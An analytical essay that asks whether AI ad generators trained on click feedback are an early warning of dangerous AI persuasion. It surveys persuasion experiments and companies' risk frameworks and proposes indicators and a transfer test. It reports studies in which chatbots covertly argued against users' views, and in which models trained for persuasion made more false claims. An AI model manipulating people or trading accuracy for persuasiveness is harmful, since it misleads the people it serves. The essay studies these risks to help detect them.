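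Researchers worried about AI persuasion pointed to advertising before anyone had published a system like AdLlama or AgenticGen. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argues that persuasion is unusually easy to train for, because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. Barnes suggests that the feedback could come from A/B tests of ads or from paying people to talk to a model and then report their opinions, and calculates that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. A platform doesn't have to pay for feedback from ads, since advertisers pay it to run them.

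Kokotajlo (2020), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, argues that software that learns constantly from a whole population might improve faster than people can adapt. People eventually learn to recognize a persuasion technique, and this used to protect them fairly well because propagandists learned from slow and noisy signals. Kokotajlo adds that small gains matter, such as messages that spread 10% more readily. Burtell and Woodside describe how an AI system can write many candidate messages, pick the most persuasive, and apply to each person what it has learned from everyone else. A closed-loop ad system works in nearly the same way.

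If large amounts of feedback can produce extraordinary persuasion, advertising is a likely place to see it first. The essays present this view with little confidence. Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools to improve slowly while defenses improve too. Barnes gives a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" will be possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, and calls the number made up. No ad comes close to meeting the definition of that term, which describes an AI that half of people would trust above other sources for days after one conversation, despite a warning that it might lie.

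### Why ads might say little about persuasion

The first problem with treating ad performance as a warning sign is that people can buy something cheap without changing their convictions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, and secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. Position explains little of this difference, because only 26.8% chose a sponsored book when a chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally.

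That is a huge effect, but on a choice people hardly cared about. Afterward they could swap the book for $1, and roughly two-thirds did, with no detectable effect of persuasion on how many. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people valued the promoted books as much as the ones they chose freely. That seems right, but most people valued them at less than a dollar. A shopper who doesn't mind which lamp they get is about as easy to steer. Someone's vote or religion is probably harder to change, because it is connected to friends, habits and many other beliefs.

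The second problem is that an ad gets only a few seconds of attention, and Barnes knew of no scalable way to change political beliefs in such short contacts. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes also argues that our ancestors had a lot to lose from strangers who could easily manipulate them, so evolution should have left few easy tricks that still work. This argument is strongest for brief contact with an untrustworthy source, such as an ad, and much weaker for an assistant or companion that somebody talks to every day.

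Rival ads can also cancel each other out. Two lamp sellers with the same ad generator may just take customers from each other. Kokotajlo makes this point about ideologies, whose balance of power might not change if they all had equally good persuasion tools, but doubts that access will be equal because bigger groups have more money and data. Rivalry also doesn't fully protect customers, since both sellers want them to buy a lamp instead of saving the money.

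Skeptics also point out that history has few clear examples of extraordinary persuaders. Famous politicians usually rose to prominence only once, in one setting, and successful salespeople owe a lot to finding the right customers and making many attempts. If the best humans are only slightly more persuasive than average, there may be little skill for a machine to learn.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supports the premise that people differ little in persuasive ability, but not the conclusion that machines can't exceed the human range. The researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. These winners moved opinions by 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 for people chosen at random and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Ability varied little within each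 group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. But the AI models averaged 13.9 points, higher than any of the 318 estimates for individual humans.

### What makes AI persuasive in conversation

The largest experiments on AI persuasion involve conversations, not ads. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

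The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.59 | Higher in larger models with the same post-training |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | Down 12.5 points |
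| A reward model that picks the best reply (open models) | +2.32 | Down 2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | Up 4.9 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 over a basic prompt | Down from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, and both mattered more than model size. The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the 3.19-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Personalizing the arguments added only 0.43 points.

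The reward model resembles the ones that platforms use for ads. It was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and it then chose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. It raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only 0.63 points on average, or about 6% of a typical effect. Feedback seems to help weak models more, which is a reason to expect a smaller gain from click training on a current model than AdLlama had in 2024.

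More persuasive models were less accurate, mainly because they made more factual claims. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. A company that optimized a chatbot for persuasion could therefore end up with more false claims as a side effect, without benefiting from them.

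*AI out-persuades expert humans* confirms that the amount of information is important to persuasion. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as much as the debaters, at the same speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An ad has room for only two or three claims, so an ad generator can't learn to persuade by supplying many of them, which is the method that explains most of AI's measured advantage in conversation.

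After five to ten months, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Paid study participants agree to discuss an issue with the AI, which real users may not. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. With some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation about the policy moved another group's views by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

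The chatbot mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it. Even among people who got a persuasive conversation because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Ad platforms can put a message in front of almost anyone, as often as advertisers will pay for, but they can't hold people's attention for ten minutes. A sales agent that chats with customers, like Meta's Business Agent, can do both, so its results would be a better warning sign of dangerous persuasion than those of ordinary ads.

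### Whether skill at selling would transfer

Nobody has published a direct test of whether training on ads improves other kinds of persuasion. The closest evidence is Hackenburg and colleagues' petition and donation experiments, which measured both what people thought and what they did. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on support for a petition barely correlated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In a second experiment, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst of the eight for getting them to sign.

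Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Clicks and purchases are actions, like signatures, so an ad system that learns from them may become good at getting people to do what they were already inclined to do, but learn little about changing minds. This would still be dangerous in some settings. A campaign can win an election by mobilizing its own supporters, and a scammer only needs people who are already tempted.

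These correlations are weak evidence, though. With only 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and noise in each estimate pushes the correlation toward zero. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to explain. The results rule out a close link between changing minds and prompting action, but not a moderate one.

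Bad habits may transfer more easily than skill, since Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models also invented more facts in a house-selling task.

Another reason to doubt that ads would give the first warning is that a company could train a political persuader on political conversations, without an ad platform. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, participants' time for the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model would have cost about $170,000. The models that beat world-champion debaters got there through general training, since none of their developers has reported training them on ad results. Someone who had watched only ads would have seen click-through rates (CTRs) rise by a few percent and missed the models' gain in persuasiveness.

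### What the risk frameworks track

AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous enough to test for. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The new level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior "in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists it under misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory. To test for it, researchers randomly assign people to a source without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. They then measure changes in attitudes and behavior, and record both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts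 it.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. At the highest level, a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The best results so far are well short of that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, but acting on that opinion would have required no sacrifice from them.

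OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked risks because OpenAI judged that it doesn't meet the criteria for severe harm. The framework now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well, because opinions shift gradually and other people can argue back. OpenAI instead deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal. Mowshowitz agrees that persuasion partly requires a response from society but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

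The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also set no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. It requires providers of the most powerful models to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three other risks, because large-scale manipulation could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. It singles out long interactions and influence that people can't detect. But Meta declined to sign the code, and a specialized ad generator could easily be too small for these rules. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is the same size as AgenticGen's planner, took about a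 fourteenth of that.

None of the four frameworks calls for commercial data such as ad results. Even Google, which runs one of the world's largest ad businesses, recruits people for experiments instead. This is mostly sensible, since researchers running an experiment can control who sees what and test high-stakes subjects. But if an ad generator did become unusually persuasive, these frameworks would give nobody outside the ad team a reason to investigate.

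### Six possible indicators

| Indicator | Validity | Sensitivity | False alarms | Public availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental sales per impression over time | Fair: a real effect on behavior, but only on shopping | Low | Discounts, better targeting, a strong economy | None |
| Gain per training round | Fair with random audiences and a fixed set of old ads, otherwise poor | High for clicks, low for sales | Clickbait, a weak starting model | Occasional papers |
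| Best-of-N gap (the best ad's lead over the average) | Poor | High | Very common, from luck and larger N | A few archives |
| Success on unfamiliar products | Good for general selling skill | Moderate | New products that resemble old ones | None |
| Later regret or refunds | Good for manipulation, poor for honest persuasion | Low and slow | Faulty goods, late deliveries | Almost none |
| Advertising's share of GDP | Very poor | Very low | Rivalry between advertisers, budgets that move from shops to ads | Full |

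Advertising's share of world GDP is the most public indicator of dangerous AI persuasion, but the least useful. Burtell and Woodside put it at about 0.75% in 2021. If it doubled, as Zuckerberg's forecast of strong growth might allow, sellers could be spending more because their rivals do, without getting anyone to buy more. The share could also barely change while ads did serious harm. If manipulative ads got 100,000 vulnerable people to spend an extra $1,000 a year each, and the platforms kept all of it, the share would rise by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

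Success on unfamiliar products is the most promising of the six. A platform could leave whole categories, such as musical instruments and insurance, out of the training data, then compare how much training raised CTR for those products and for familiar ones. If CTR rose by 2.7% for familiar products and 0.2% for the others, the generator would mostly have learned about particular products. If it rose by 2.5% for the others, the generator would have learned something about people. The test would take about 1.1 million impressions per version of the generator for each group of products, which a large platform could easily provide. Clicks are an imperfect measure, but the comparison would still distinguish general skill from product knowledge.

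Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to measure regret. They told people which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who chose the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen it. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points. Showing a "Sponsored" label from the start did not change the drop. A platform could do the same with a random sample of buyers by explaining how it had chosen their ad and offering an easy refund. This would catch more regret than counting ordinary returns.

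### Twenty rounds of training

AgenticGen's single round of training raised CTR by 2.72%. If every later round produced the same relative gain, 20 rounds would raise CTR by 71% (1.0272²⁰ − 1). At a month per round, about the time ByteDance took to collect its training pairs, this would take 20 months. The result is very sensitive to these assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in CTR after 20 rounds |
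|---|---|
| Every round adds 2.72% | 71% |
| Every round adds 5% | 165% |
| Every round adds 1% | 22% |
| The first round adds 2.72%, and each later one adds 80% as much as the one before | 14% |
| Every round adds 2.72%, but a third of the accumulated gain fades before the next | about 8% |

The second and third rows matter because the true gain from the first round is uncertain. In the fourth row, the easiest improvements come first, and later gains shrink so fast that even an unlimited number of rounds would add only about 14%. In the fifth row, the audience tires of whatever currently works, so the generator would have to keep learning just to stay about 8% ahead.

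Competition could keep total clicks from rising even if every A/B test showed a gain. In each test, the new ads compete with old ones for the same people's attention, so some of the extra clicks may have been taken from the old ads. Once every advertiser uses the new generator, that part of the gain disappears, but the next round's test will show a similar gain for the same reason. A company could report 20 successful rounds while people clicked on no more ads than before.

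The gains could also be larger if a better base model learned more from the same data, or if a platform shortened the rounds from a month to a day.

Even the full 71% gain would be less dramatic than it sounds, raising a CTR of 2% to 3.4%. If persuasion grew in proportion, an ad that raised purchases by 5% would raise them by about 8.6%. With the spread found in political ads, the best of ten ads is about 1.8 times as persuasive as the average, so 20 rounds would make the average ad roughly as good as today's best of ten. The trend would matter more than the level, since gains that continued for 20 rounds without shrinking would suggest that ads had not yet reached the limit of their persuasiveness.

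### Results that would change the assessment

It would be a reason for concern if new ads outsold a fixed set of old ads by a steadily growing margin, in tests that assigned audiences at random and counted all purchases, particularly if the trend lasted ten rounds or more and held for products outside the training data. There would be more reason for concern if refunds or regret rose along with sales, or if most of the gain came from a small group of buyers. A high click-through rate, a record quarter or one very successful ad shouldn't count for much, because better targeting, lower prices and luck can all produce them.

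The most informative result would come from the missing transfer test, which would compare how well an ad-trained generator and the same generator without ad training persuade people about subjects that nobody advertises, such as a local planning dispute or whether to share a work password in a simulated office. If opinions vary by about 20 points after adjusting for what people thought before, detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 6,400 people per version. That sample size is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments were several times larger, but only the platforms have the trained generators.

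If the trained version did better by several points, the risk frameworks should include results from ads. If the two versions scored within a point of each other on both opinions and actions, there would be little reason to treat ad performance as a sign of general persuasive ability. The researchers should survey people again a month later, since an effect that disappears by then is much less dangerous. They should also count false claims, because training on ads could make a generator less honest without making it more convincing.
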